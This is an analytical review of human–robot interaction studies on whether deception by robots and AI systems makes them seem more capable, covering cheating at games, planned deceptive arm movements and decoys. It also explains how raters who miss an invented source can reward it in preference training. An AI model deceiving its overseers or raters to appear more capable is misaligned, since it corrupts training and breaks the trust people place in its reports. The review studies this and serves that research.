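# Does Deceptive Behavior Make AI Systems Seem More Capable to Human Overseers?

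## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

Researchers in human–robot interaction (HRI) have long studied machines that mislead people, and researchers studying large language models have more recently taken up the subject. Much of this work is about whether such deception is ethical or whether it damages trust. A narrower question is whether people think an AI system is more or less capable than before after it misleads them. The answer matters because people's judgments help determine how developers train AI systems, which systems pass their tests and where organizations use them.

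In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020), 80 people each played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a small humanoid robot. With one group of 20, the robot cheated twice. Both times, after losing a round, it changed its hand to the gesture that beat the player's and announced, "Yes, I win!"

A player who glanced away at the wrong moment sees only a winning gesture. This is unnoticed deception, because the player wrongly believes that the robot won fairly. If the player's opinion of the robot's skill changes at all, it should rise, because a false win looks just like a real one. The effect would be slight in rock-paper-scissors, which is mostly luck, but it could be large in a task where results reflect skill, such as writing a program.

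A player who sees the robot's hand move may decide that a motor slipped. If the player mistakes deception for a fault in this way, the robot looks less reliable and probably less capable, but not dishonest.

Another player sees the same movement and takes it as deliberate, which makes it recognized deception. To cheat on purpose, the robot would have to detect the player's gesture, work out which gesture beats it and act on a goal of winning. A minute earlier, the player may not have credited the robot with any of that. But the cheating was also clumsy and done in plain sight, so the player's estimate of the robot's ability could rise or fall. Their estimate of its honesty almost certainly falls.

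None of these players would have learned much about the robot's real ability, because a person at a computer outside the room was controlling it.

Small details of a robot's behavior can determine whether people see it as intentional or as a malfunction. *Can a Robot Bribe a Human?* (Sandoval, Brandstetter and Bartneck, 2016) summarizes an earlier experiment by Short and colleagues, in which players tended to see intention when the robot changed its hand, but a malfunction when it cheated only in words. In the 2016 paper's own experiment, the robot changed its hand in order to lose, as a bribe, before asking the player for a favor. Only 10% of participants reported the bribe in a questionnaire, and three of sixty described it in an interview as a malfunction. These figures don't show exactly how many people noticed the bribe, because two of the four groups received none and people do not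 report everything they notice. Still, they are low enough that an experimenter should not assume people will notice a visible trick. Researchers writing on Robohub report that a robot's expressive cues also appear to lead people to see its mistake as a social violation rather than a technical malfunction.

### What counts as deception

Scholars disagree on how to define deception. In *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a systematic review of 16 studies, Esposito, Rossi and Rossi note that some researchers count any show of emotion by a robot as deceptive. The reviewers themselves think a robot cannot technically deceive, because it is an instrument and its developers bear the responsibility.

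For questions about perceived capability, a more useful definition of deception is behavior that tends to produce a false belief in an observer, and that a designer, a training process or the system's own planning selected for that reason. This definition does not depend on whether the system has inner experience, and it excludes honest errors, which also produce false beliefs. Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* gives a similar account, in which a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the usual expectations about such signals, and doing so serves some further end of the robot or a third party.

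Cheating means breaking a rule. It often involves deception, but a robot that changes its hand in full view of the player breaks a rule without necessarily fooling anyone. Bluffing and misdirection mislead within the rules. A poker player bluffs by betting heavily on a weak hand, and a footballer misdirects by looking left and passing right. Concealment means hiding a fact, a goal or an ability, and it may involve no false statement. The difference between cheating and bluffing matters when judging capability because a legal bluff can count as good play, whereas cheating may suggest that good play was not enough.

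Danaher sorts robot deception by what the misleading signal is about:

- External state deception misrepresents something in the world outside the robot.
- Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a capacity or internal state that it lacks.
- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or internal state that the robot does have.

Danaher doubts that superficial deception usually counts as deception, arguing that outward behavior is the best evidence anyone has of another's inner states. Ordinary people seem less forgiving of it. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) wrote a short story for each type of deception and gave one story to each of 498 people. In the external story, a care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon. In the superficial one, a shop robot without feelings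 complains that it will be sore tomorrow. In the hidden one, a cleaning robot secretly films a guest. Readers found the filming most deceptive and approved of it least. They found the other two about equally deceptive, but generally approved only of the care robot's lie.

When nobody notices the deception, its content should determine whether the system seems more or less capable. Observers will tend to overrate a system that fakes a skill and underrate one that hides a skill. A false statement about the world could have either effect or none, though a false report that a task is finished will usually make the system seem more capable.

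### What the studies measure

"More capable" can refer to several judgments, and studies differ in which they measure. Perceived capability is how intelligent, skilled or competent an observer judges a system to be, as opposed to how well it performs. Attributed agency is how far the observer sees the system as having goals and acting on purpose. Performance trust is the belief that the system is competent and reliable. Moral trust is the belief that it is honest, transparent and well-meaning. People trust a pocket calculator's performance almost completely, for example, but attribute almost no agency to it.

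Agency is hard to quantify. Yasuda and colleagues counted the words that players spoke to the robot. They also had two coders, who did not know which version of the robot each player had met, mark whether the player's written description treated the robot as an agent. For example, "The robot is cute and full of tricks" counted. A high score on this measure does not mean that the player thought the robot was clever.

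Many robot studies measure perceived capability with Godspeed, a questionnaire that Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009. Respondents rate the robot on five-point scales between pairs of opposite words. The HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) lists the pairs for perceived intelligence: incompetent/competent, ignorant/knowledgeable, irresponsible/responsible, unintelligent/intelligent and foolish/sensible. Researchers typically average the answers, which can hide opposite effects of deception. If a cheating robot gains a point on "intelligent" and loses a point on "responsible", the average doesn't change and the researcher reports no effect.

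The standard instrument for measuring trust in this literature is the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT). Malle and Ullman built it by asking people to sort trust-related words into groups, as they explain in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023). The current version has 20 words in five sets of four. The reliable and competent sets make up performance trust, and the ethical, transparent and benevolent sets make up moral trust. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists "skilled" and "dependable" among the performance words, and "sincere" and "principled" among the moral words.

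In the first version of the scale (Ullman and Malle, 2019, *MDMT*), people rate each word from 0 (not at all) to 7 (very), and the researcher averages the ratings within each kind of trust. Anyone who thinks it makes no sense to call a machine "ethical" can tick "Does Not Fit", which the researcher treats as a missing answer. The word "competent" appears in both Godspeed and the MDMT, so perceived capability and performance trust overlap, but performance trust also covers whether the system will do as well next time.

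It is less certain that people separate performance trust from moral trust in their answers. Malle and Ullman report that correlations among the subscales are often above 0.50, although in one study news about an agent's kindness moved the benevolence ratings more than the others. A small experiment by Jelínek and Fischer (2023), in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, also suggests some separation. People played a guessing game with a robot partner that at one stage turned mean and played against them. Moral trust fell significantly compared with the opening stage (p = 0.003), while the change in performance trust was not significant (p = 0.07). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had really changed, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. But technical problems had cut the sample from 24 people to 14, and a study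 of that size could easily miss a real change in performance trust.

There is also little published detail on how either questionnaire was built and validated. Godspeed scores 23% on a checklist of scale development and validation. The HRI Scale Database's *Multdimensional Measure of Trust* (2024) gives the current MDMT the same score, but notes that much of the detail is in Ullman's dissertation.

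### How to read a difference

In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) showed people two videos of the board game Battleship. In one, a player followed the rules; in the other, the same player moved a ship out of the line of fire and called a hit a miss. The player was a robot for some viewers and a human for others. On 7-point scales, the robot's trustworthiness rating fell from 5.63 in the honest video to 2.36 in the dishonest one, while its intelligence rating rose from 4.95 to 5.22.

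The cheating robot was rated 0.27 points higher than the honest robot for intelligence and 3.27 points lower for trustworthiness. Whether 0.27 is a lot depends on how widely viewers disagree with one another, so researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of spread, to get an effect size called Cohen's d. The standard errors in the paper imply standard deviations of roughly 1.3 points for intelligence and 1.6 for trustworthiness, so d is about 0.2 for the gain in intelligence and about 2 for the loss of trust. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly picked rating of the cheating robot's intelligence would be higher than a randomly picked rating of the honest robot's about 56% of the time. For trustworthiness, the honest robot's rating would be higher more than 90% of the time.

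The paper itself uses a different effect size, partial eta squared, which is the share of the variation in ratings that one factor accounts for after setting aside what the other factors explain. For honesty's effect on trustworthiness, across robot and human players together, it was 0.71. For intelligence, the interaction between honesty and player type had a value of 0.04. Cheating raised the robot's intelligence rating but lowered the human's from 4.68 to 4.48. The 0.04 measures how differently cheating affected the two players, so it is not a test of the robot's gain alone.

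### Overseers, raters and training

An overseer is a person whose judgment of an AI system determines how developers train it, whether it passes a test, or what people use it for. A human rater is an overseer who scores or compares individual outputs, often to produce training data.

Those ratings are used in preference-based training, which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer, or that another model predicts they would prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Typically, a language model writes two answers to the same request and a rater picks the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would pick. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read, and further training shifts the language model toward answers that score well.

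The training data usually record the rater's choice but not whether something misled the rater. Suppose one answer admits that it found no source for a claim, and the other invents a source. A rater who spots the invention can reject that answer, and training then discourages inventing sources, but a rater who misses it may well prefer the answer that looks complete, which encourages inventing them. An experiment in which everyone sees the robot cheat is therefore little direct evidence about raters who miss the deception.

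### What a good test needs

To test whether deception changes perceived capability, an experimenter needs an honest version of the same behavior for comparison. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, the control robot paused to stretch its hand, so players in both groups saw an unexpected hand movement. Jelínek and Fischer's comparison was weaker. Their robot went through its behaviors in the same order for everyone, so the ratings given after it turned against its partner also reflect whatever came before.

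The deceptive and honest versions should also succeed equally often, because cheaters tend to win and winning makes them look skilled. The cheating robot that Yasuda and colleagues used turned two losses into wins, while their control robot lost those rounds. Sandoval and colleagues had the opposite problem, since their robot cheated to lose. The Battleship videos are better matched because the player wins in both. For a language model, equal success means comparing honest and deceptive answers of the same true quality, which someone other than the rater must establish.

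Finally, the experimenter has to check whether each observer noticed the deception and took it as deliberate. Rosero and colleagues asked their readers to describe, in their own words, which behavior they had been thinking about. Ullman and colleagues report no such check, although they excluded viewers who had not understood the rules. The collapse in trustworthiness suggests that most of their viewers saw the cheat. The check should come after the ratings, because asking "Did the robot cheat?" can plant the idea. Even then, comparing people who noticed with people who did not can mislead, since those who noticed may have been more attentive or more suspicious from the start. A stronger design randomly assigns which observers learn about the deception.

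## Does a robot that cheats look more intelligent?

Researchers sometimes summarize the experiments on cheating robots as showing that cheating makes a robot look smarter. Esposito and colleagues conclude that people were more likely to attribute intelligence and intention to robots that deceived, particularly when the deception seemed strategic. *Human Dishonesty in the Presence of a Robot* (Petisca, Leite and colleagues, 2022) says that people seem to see robots as more intelligent than humans when they cheat.

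The evidence that cheating at a game makes a robot look more intelligent is weaker than these summaries suggest. Several experiments indicate that people are more likely to see a cheating robot as having goals and acting on purpose. Only the Battleship experiment found that people rated a cheating robot as more intelligent than an honest one, and the difference was small.

### Changing a hand or misreporting the result

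In 2010, Short and colleagues had 73 university students play rock-paper-scissors with a robot called Nico. For one group, the robot followed the rules. For another, it announced that it had won when it had lost. For a third, it changed its hand to the winning gesture after seeing the student's. Yasuda and colleagues' robot used the same trick ten years later.

Afterwards, the experimenters asked the students whether anything about Nico's behavior had seemed unusual. They counted the active and passive verbs in the students' descriptions of the robot, on the theory that people use active verbs for things with a will of their own. The robot is the one acting in "It switched to rock to beat me," but in "it was badly programmed," someone else acted on it.

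According to Esposito and colleagues, students who saw the hand change usually called it cheating, and they used a higher ratio of active to passive verbs than the other two groups. They described the robot as wanting to win and planning how to do it. Students who heard the false announcement more often attributed it to a mistake, such as poor programming or software that misread a gesture.

Both robots claimed unearned wins, but the two tricks suggest different things about the robot's abilities. A robot that shows paper, loses to scissors and announces a win may have misread the player's hand. A robot that switches from paper to rock seems to have read the hand correctly and chosen the gesture that beats it. Students who blamed a classification error probably thought less of the robot's abilities, although the experimenters did not test this.

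A 2011 experiment by Vázquez and colleagues suggests that people readily mistake a robot's false announcement for a malfunction. A robot refereed a game of whack-a-mole for 24 students. In its dishonest modes, it named whoever had lost the most so far as the winner when players responded at nearly the same time. Players struggled to tell the honest referee from the dishonest one, and the more suspicious players agreed more strongly that the robot was malfunctioning.

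Short and colleagues also measured how much the students said to the robot. According to Yasuda and colleagues, students spoke more to a robot that cheated, and the experimenters took this as a sign that the students saw it as an agent. This is weak evidence, since people also talk to machines they don't see as agents.

The verb count has a different problem, because it partly measures whether students recognized the trick. Cheating implies intent, so anyone who reports that a robot cheated has to describe it as acting on purpose. But students who heard a false announcement could also have called it cheating, and they more often called it a mistake, so the count doesn't only measure recognition.

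Neither measure is a rating of intelligence. Ullman and colleagues, Yasuda and colleagues, and the reviewers summarize the 2010 experiment, but none mentions that students rated the cheating robot as more intelligent.

### Cheating to win or cheating to lose

Whether a robot cheats to win or to lose, it has to see the player's gesture, choose one that beats or loses to it, and change its hand in time. If people see a cheating robot as an agent because the trick looks difficult, they should be just as likely to do so when it cheats to lose.

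In 2015, Litoiu and colleagues compared four versions of the hand change, in which the robot cheated to win, cheated to lose, turned a win into a tie, or turned a loss into a tie. Yasuda and colleagues report that players were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other version, both during the game and afterwards.

Summarizing research on cheating robots, Petisca and colleagues write that people don't seem to mind when a robot cheats in their favor, but notice the cheating more when it is against them. That would help explain why so few people reported the bribe in Sandoval and colleagues' experiment, in which the robot changed its hand to lose.

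The robot that turned a loss into a tie cheated for its own benefit and took a win away from the player, yet players were less likely to see it as an agent than the robot that cheated to win. Perhaps people react mainly to losing, or perhaps a robot looks confused when it settles for a tie although it could have picked the winning gesture. In either case, attributed agency changed although the robot showed much the same ability each time, which is a reason not to treat a rise in attributed agency as a rise in perceived capability.

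### The Battleship ratings

Ullman and colleagues asked about intelligence directly. They recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them 50 cents each. They excluded people who had trouble with the videos, did not understand the rules well, failed a check question or were not native English speakers. Of the 179 who remained, 92 watched a robot player (a Nao, which is a small humanoid) and 87 watched a human.

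Every viewer watched an honest video and a dishonest one, and rated the player after each. Half saw the honest video first, and half saw the dishonest one first. The instructions prohibited moving a ship once the game had begun, so viewers knew the move was illegal. A divider hid each player's ships from the opponent, so viewers could see a trick that the opponent could not. The cheater went on to win. In the rock-paper-scissors experiments, by contrast, the robot changed its hand in front of the person it was cheating.

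The intelligence score is the average of two 7-point ratings, one for "intelligence" and one for "cleverness". A viewer might call a player clever because of one neat trick without thinking the player especially able. The paper reports only the combined score, so readers cannot tell which rating produced the difference.

| Average rating | Honest robot | Cheating robot | Honest human | Cheating human |
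|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and cleverness | 4.95 | 5.22 | 4.68 | 4.48 |
| Intentionality | 4.91 | 5.29 | 5.02 | 5.81 |

Averaged across robot and human players, cheating made almost no difference to the intelligence score, which was 4.82 for honest players and 4.85 for dishonest ones (p = 0.73). The effect of cheating differed significantly between robot and human players (interaction p = 0.01), but this could be because cheating raised the robot's score, lowered the human's, or did a little of both. The paper states that people perceived the robot as more intelligent when it was dishonest, but reports no separate test of the increase in the robot's score.

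The published figures allow a rough test of each change in score. The interaction result implies that the change in a viewer's score from one video to the other had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. With 92 viewers, the standard error of the average change, which is how much it would typically vary by chance, is about 0.13 points. The robot's rise of 0.27 is about 2.1 times that, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.52 points, so the true gain could be close to zero. By the same method, the human's fall of 0.20 has a p-value of about 0.13. These estimates assume that the changes in score varied equally in the two groups.

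So the rise in the robot's intelligence rating would probably have passed the usual test for significance, but only just. Ullman and colleagues had predicted that viewers would rate the robot as less intelligent than the human whether or not it cheated, but not how cheating would change either rating. They also ran nine tests, three for each of three outcomes. With that many tests, a p-value of 0.04 for an unpredicted effect is a reason to repeat the experiment rather than a firm finding.

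Whether the player was a robot or a human affected intelligence ratings more than whether it cheated. Viewers gave the robot an average intelligence score of 5.09 and the human 4.58. They rated the robot as more intelligent when both players cheated, as Petisca and colleagues report, but also when both were honest. One possible reason, unrelated to cheating, is that the humans in the videos used a sheet of paper to keep track of the game, while viewers read that the robot would use its memory.

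Cheating had a clearer effect on ratings of intentionality, which rose from 4.97 to 5.55 across both types of player (p < 0.001). But much of that increase came from ratings of the human player. The robot's rating rose by 0.38 points, or about 2.2 standard errors by a similar calculation. Taken alone, the Battleship experiment provides only slightly better evidence that cheating makes a robot seem more intentional than that cheating makes it seem more intelligent. Ullman and colleagues also suspect that the word "intentionality" confused some viewers.

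The human player was rated as much more intentional when cheating but, if anything, slightly less intelligent. This is evidence against the idea that an agent looks smarter whenever it seems to act on purpose.

### Cheating, cursing and insulting

Cheating is rude, and Yasuda and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether people might see agency in any robot that is rude to them. Besides the 20 people whose robot cheated and the 20 whose robot stretched its hand, 20 played against a robot that cursed and 20 against one that insulted them. The robot behaved this way the first two times it lost between rounds 11 and 20. The cursing robot swore and conceded the round. The insulting robot also conceded, but added, "you still suck at this game."

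All three kinds of bad behavior provoked visible emotion far more often than the stretch did. The cursing and insulting robots amused more players than the cheating robot did, and the cheating robot was more likely to make people angry, confused or surprised.

The difference in players' speech was larger. The two rounds with special behavior made up 6.7% of the 30-round game. Players in the control group spoke 6.5% of their words in those rounds, about what one would expect if the stretch had no effect. The figure was 10% for the cursing robot, 15% for the insulting robot and 35% for the cheating robot. Cheating differed significantly from the stretch and from cursing, but not quite from insulting (p = 0.061). Players in the cheating group varied widely, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, so some protested at length and others probably said very little.

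After the game, players described the robot in writing. Those who had played with the cheating robot were more likely than the control group to describe it as an agent (p = 0.003) and as having beliefs, intentions or desires (p < 0.008). One complained of its "unreadable expression and smug attitude". Cursing and insulting did not significantly increase these descriptions compared with the control group.

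The data support the claim that cheating raises attributed agency compared with a harmless, unexpected movement. They don't establish that cheating has a larger effect than other rudeness, because the direct comparisons of cheating with cursing and with insulting were not significant. Players in all three groups attributed more agency to the robot than the control group did, and a larger experiment might have found that cursing and insulting have an effect too.

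The written descriptions have the same weakness as the verb counts in the 2010 experiment. For example, the coders counted "The robot rigged the game in his own favor" as attributing beliefs, intentions or desires. A coder could easily guess from a sentence like that which robot the player had met. Someone whose robot only stretched its hand had much less reason to write about its motives.

The rating closest to intelligence that Yasuda and colleagues report is "knowledgeable". They found no significant increase over the control group for the cheating robot, only for the insulting one (p = 0.049). They suggest that players may have inferred from the insult that the robot considered itself the better player.

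That result doesn't rule out a gain as large as the one in the Battleship videos, about 0.2 standard deviations. A comparison between two groups of 20 would detect a difference that small only about one time in ten, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 400 people in each group. Knowledge is also only one part of intelligence, and a robot has little opportunity to show knowledge in rock-paper-scissors.

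### Cheating robots compared with cheating humans

In 2019, a different team compared people's reactions to a cheating robot and a cheating human in live play. As in the earlier experiments, people engaged strongly with the cheating robot and reacted to its cheating with hostility. They did not react that way to the human, and they found playing with the robot more uncomfortable.

Yet they rated the robot as less competent, less warm, and less of an agent than the human. The researchers attributed this mainly to the robot being less humanlike to begin with. People can evidently react strongly to a robot's cheating without thinking highly of its mind, which is another reason to be careful about using word counts to measure agency.

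The result seems to conflict with the Battleship ratings, in which the robot scored higher than the human, but the two experiments differ in several ways. People in the 2019 experiment were players rather than viewers, and they rated competence rather than intelligence and cleverness. A gap between the ratings of a cheating robot and a cheating human also doesn't show how cheating affected either rating, because people may well rate an honest robot below an honest human too.

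### When the robot has also made a mistake

In the Battleship videos, the robot's trick works and it wins. Wijnen, Coenen and Grzyb (2017) instead studied a robot that lied to cover up a failure, denying its own mistake and blaming the person it was working with. Esposito and colleagues report that participants then rated the robot as less friendly, kind and responsible, but that its perceived intelligence did not change significantly.

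With only 14 participants, the experiment could reliably detect only a large change, of around 0.8 standard deviations, even though it compared each person's ratings before and after the lie. The experimenters also used Godspeed, so a fall on "responsible" could have hidden a rise on another intelligence item.

Even if the intelligence rating really did stay the same, blaming someone else could still have affected how capable the robot seemed. The robot's mistake should have lowered people's opinion of its ability, and a skillful lie might have raised it. Separating the two effects would require comparing this robot with one that made the same mistake and admitted it.

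In a 2023 experiment by Rossi and Rossi, 37 people played a memory card game while a robot made suggestions. People who received deliberately wrong suggestions had significantly less faith in the robot's capabilities than people who received honest ones. But a robot that deliberately gives wrong advice looks just like one that doesn't know the right answer, so the players may have been judging its performance rather than its dishonesty.

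### How far the findings can be generalized

The evidence on agency is more consistent than the evidence on intelligence, but the experiments are not fully independent. Brian Scassellati, a roboticist at Yale University, co-wrote the Short, Litoiu, Ullman and Yasuda papers. Three of the four experiments used rock-paper-scissors, and Yasuda and colleagues reused the questionnaire from the 2010 experiment and the code and protocols from the 2015 one. The 2019 comparison offers some outside support because it partly reproduced the earlier reactions to a cheating robot.

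The evidence on intelligence depends mostly on one online experiment. No one appears to have published a direct replication of the Battleship ratings as of late 2026. A good replication would have many more viewers, separate "intelligence" from "cleverness", and test the robot's ratings on their own as the main result.

In all of these experiments, which recorded people's reactions between 2010 and 2023, experimenters decided in advance when and how the robot would cheat. Many participants had probably never played a game with a robot before. Ullman and colleagues suggest that surprise may have raised the robot's intelligence rating, and propose testing this by having people interact with a robot repeatedly. If they are right, the effect could shrink as people get used to deceptive machines.

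In their 2025 review, Esposito and colleagues base their support for higher intelligence ratings on robots that misled people about where they were about to move, without breaking any rules. They included only studies in which the participants were themselves the target of the deception, so the Battleship experiment, which used videos of someone else's game, did not qualify. They rate the overall certainty of the evidence as low to moderate.

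## Does bluffing or misdirection within the rules make a robot look smarter?

Unlike cheating, a bluff within the rules can count as good play, so if deception ever makes a robot seem more capable, the effect should be easiest to find here.

In experiments, people who discover that a robot has bluffed them tend to rate it as a better opponent or want it on their own team. There is much less evidence that they think it is more intelligent, and none of these experiments compared a bluffing robot with an honest robot that did equally well.

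### How a robot bluffs with its movements

In most of this research, the robot bluffs by moving as if it were heading somewhere else. *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) describes how a robot can plan such a movement. In the paper's main example, a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles while a person tries to guess which one.

The robot needs a model of how the person guesses. Dragan and colleagues assume that people expect robots to move efficiently. An observer can then judge each possible goal by how much of a detour the movement would be if the robot were heading there. The detour is the cost of the path so far, plus the cost of the cheapest route from the current position to the goal, minus the cost of the cheapest route from the starting point to the goal. Cost here is the square of the robot's speed, added up over the movement, which favors short and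 smooth paths. The probability that the observer assigns to a goal is then proportional to:

P(goal) × e^(−detour)

P(goal) is how likely the observer thought that goal was before the robot moved. Suppose both bottles seemed equally likely at first, and the hand has since moved so that the detour is 0.2 if it is going to the left bottle and 1.6 if it is going to the right one. The two weights are e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, and e^(−1.6), or about 0.20, so the observer should be about 80% confident that the robot wants the left bottle.

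If the robot actually wants the right bottle, it can use the same formula to mislead. It starts with the direct path and calculates how likely the observer would think the right bottle was at each moment. Then it bends the path a little to lower that probability, checks that the arm won't hit anything, and repeats. By changing what the calculation tries to achieve, Dragan and colleagues produced different kinds of bluff:

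- An exaggerated path makes the wrong goal seem as likely as possible the whole way. The hand swings out toward the wrong bottle, further than it would need to go to pick it up, and turns back late.
- A switching path suggests the wrong goal, then the real one, then the wrong one again, before ending at the real one.
- An ambiguous path keeps the two goals about equally likely until the robot has to commit.

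Exaggeration comes naturally to people. When Dragan and colleagues asked six people without special training to draw deceptive paths for a simple on-screen robot, the participants exaggerated in 67% of cases. In an online test, 313 people each watched part of a movement and guessed where the robot was going. The exaggerated path misled them most, at least when used once, and the ambiguous path came second.

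### Playing against a bluffing arm

Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play against the arm to find out what they thought of a robot that moves this way. Each player tried to work out which bottle the robot was reaching for and take it first, with more points for doing so quickly. In two practice rounds, the robot reached directly for one bottle and then the other. In the next round, it used a deceptive path. Players rated the robot on 7-point scales before and after the deceptive round.

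The robot's rating as an adversary rose significantly (p < 0.001), and its trustworthiness rating fell (p < 0.01). Players also found it more engaging (p = 0.03), but this difference was not significant after correcting for testing several ratings at once. The average intelligence rating rose by 0.75 points, which was not significant (p = 0.11). In their discussion, Dragan and colleagues nevertheless list intelligence among the ratings that rose significantly.

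With 12 people, a p-value of 0.11 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.7 points. So the result is compatible with no gain, or with a gain several times larger than the 0.27 points in the Battleship experiment. If the true gain were as large as the observed one, an experimenter would need about 34 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment also had no group whose robot played honestly in the last round, so part of any change could come from spending more time with the robot.

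Only seven of the 12 players thought the robot had deceived them intentionally. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand, and three assumed the arm had to move that way, for example "because it had to stretch its arm out". Terada and Ito (2011) point out in *HAI for Deceiving People* that an observer can always explain surprising behavior by supposing either that the machine has a hidden intention or that something went wrong with it.

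The players' explanations seem to have mattered less for the adversary rating than for the others. It rose significantly both among players who saw the bluff as intentional and among those who did not. Dragan and colleagues suggest this is because the movement helped the robot win either way. These groups are too small to settle the matter, but an adversary rating may reflect how hard people find a machine to beat rather than how clever they think it is.

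### Bluffing again and again

A bluff that works once can reveal the robot's goal if the robot keeps repeating it. If a robot with two possible goals always moves toward the wrong one first, an observer who has noticed this can infer that the other is its real goal.

Dragan and colleagues describe the problem as a game. The robot either points to its real goal or lies, and the person either trusts the robot or bets against it. The winner of each round gains one point, and the loser loses one. If the robot lies with probability q, a person who always trusts it gains 1 − 2q points per round on average, and a person who always bets against it gains 2q − 1. The robot does best by lying exactly half the time, because both averages are then zero and no fixed policy beats it.

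In an online test of this, 51 people each watched an on-screen robot in six rounds. They guessed its goal halfway through each movement, then saw where it went. For one group the robot always exaggerated its movements, for another it always moved ambiguously, and for a third it exaggerated at first and then mixed deceptive movements with honest ones.

In the first round, exaggeration fooled everyone who saw it, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40%. By the last round, people had learned to discount exaggeration, and the ambiguous path was significantly more deceptive (p < 0.01). The mixed strategy caused the most wrong guesses overall, because the robot's hints were sometimes true and people kept believing them.

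Nobody rated the robot's intelligence in this experiment, but the results suggest that ratings collected after a single bluff, as in the bottle game, may not last. A robot might look mechanical after repeating the same trick six times but keep looking clever if it varied its tricks.

An experiment in Ayub, Morales and Banerjee's *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2021) appears to support the second possibility. They programmed a simulated robot to choose among exaggerated, switching, ambiguous and direct paths. Each time the robot took one kind of path, it became less likely to take that kind again soon. They expected even the direct path, which is honest, to mislead people who had learned to anticipate a bluff. Thirty people played 20 rounds against this adaptive program, and 30 played against one that chose paths at random. As the rounds went on, people got better at predicting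 the random program, but not the adaptive one.

Afterwards, the people who had faced the adaptive program rated it on scales from 1 to 7. Its average intelligence rating was 6.8, and everyone said the robot's movements were intentional. Ayub and colleagues conclude that intelligence ratings increased significantly.

Their test cannot show an increase, however, because they compared the average with a fixed value of 3.5, not with ratings of an honest robot, the random program, or ratings from before the game. An honest robot might also have scored well above 3.5, which is below the midpoint of 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. It is also unclear whether people rated a change or a level, since the paper says they rated how the robot's intelligence "changed" but describes the scale only as running from lowest to highest.

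Ayub and colleagues also report averages that 30 whole-number ratings cannot produce. Their average for intelligence is 6.805, but the closest possible values are 6.800 and 6.833. Their averages for trust, deception and entertainment have the same problem. People may have been able to give fractional ratings, or some answers may be missing, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The high intelligence score shows at most that people thought well of a robot they could not predict.

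### Discovering a hidden object

The best evidence that a discovered trick can make a robot seem more capable comes from Gray and Breazeal (2014), who built a robot that plans what a person will see. Before acting, the robot runs a simulated copy of itself through possible sequences of actions, faster than real time. The simulation tracks which objects the person could see from their position, and therefore what they would believe. The robot then picks a sequence that leaves the person with the target belief.

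The researchers tested this with a simple game in which the robot carries an object to its goal area and the human player wins by choosing the same object. In the online experiment, 113 people watched a video of the robot's turn, filmed from the player's position. One group saw the robot openly carry a toy football while it hid a cylinder behind its back. Another group could tell that it was hiding something, but not what. A third saw it carry the cylinder openly.

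Of the 41 people who saw the decoy football, 31 chose it. Gray and Breazeal then showed the first two groups the same scene from another angle, which revealed the cylinder. They asked people before and after whether they would want the robot on their team in a future game.

| What the robot did | Wanted it as a teammate after the first video | After the second video |
|---|---|---|
| Showed a football, hid the cylinder | 10 of 41 | 26 of 41 |
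| Hid the cylinder, showed nothing | 21 of 37 | 23 of 37 |
| Carried the cylinder openly | 9 of 35 | (no second video) |

The decoy made the robot look worse until people noticed it, as one would expect when a system hides a skill. At first, people thought the robot was giving its choice away, and only 24% wanted it as a teammate, about the same as for the robot that really did give its choice away. Once they saw the trick, 63% wanted it.

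The group that saw only an empty-handed display also watched a second video, but it showed them no new ability, and their preference hardly changed. So the large shift in the decoy group probably did not come from watching the robot twice or answering the same question twice.

People in the decoy group also rated their agreement with four statements about the robot's performance and mental functions. All four ratings changed significantly when people learned about the trick (p < 0.01), and Gray and Breazeal report that people rated the robot's capabilities more highly. They report no comparison with another group for these ratings.

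Not everyone who saw the hidden cylinder thought the robot had a plan. After the second video, 18 of the 41 chose the cylinder, and 11 of those wrote something about the robot hiding it or trying to mislead them. But 15 had no preference, and six of these described the robot's movements without mentioning a motive. Three others now thought the robot so devious that they could not tell which object it would play.

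### Hiding an ability

A robot can also mislead people about how fast or clever it is. *Can Humans Be Deceived by a Robot?* (Terada and Ito, 2011) describes an experiment with Darumasan ga Koronda, a Japanese children's game similar to red light, green light. One player chants a phrase while the others creep closer, then tries to catch them moving. The robot at first appeared unintelligent and unable to chant or move quickly, but then it suddenly sped up.

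According to Esposito and colleagues, the 2010 version of this research involved 20 people. After the robot sped up, they felt more strongly that it had outwitted them and found its movements less predictable. The review does not list a rating of intelligence among the measures.

If people had rated the robot's ability, their ratings would presumably have risen, but not necessarily because of the deception. They had just seen the robot do something they had thought it could not do. Anyone who learns that a robot is fast should think it more capable than before, even if it was slow earlier because of a low battery. This may also explain part of the change in Gray and Breazeal's experiment. To isolate the effect of deception, an experimenter would have to reveal the same ability to two groups and tell only one that the robot had hidden it on purpose.

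### Feints in a running game

*Deceptive actions to improve the attribution of rationality to playing robotic agents* (De Oliveira, Donadoni and colleagues, 2021) tested feints in a faster, more physical game. A wheeled robot about the height of a small child tried to knock over one of four towers at the corners of a four-meter square. The player captured a tower by holding down its button until four lights came on, and had to keep running to block the robot from the others. The robot won if any tower fell.

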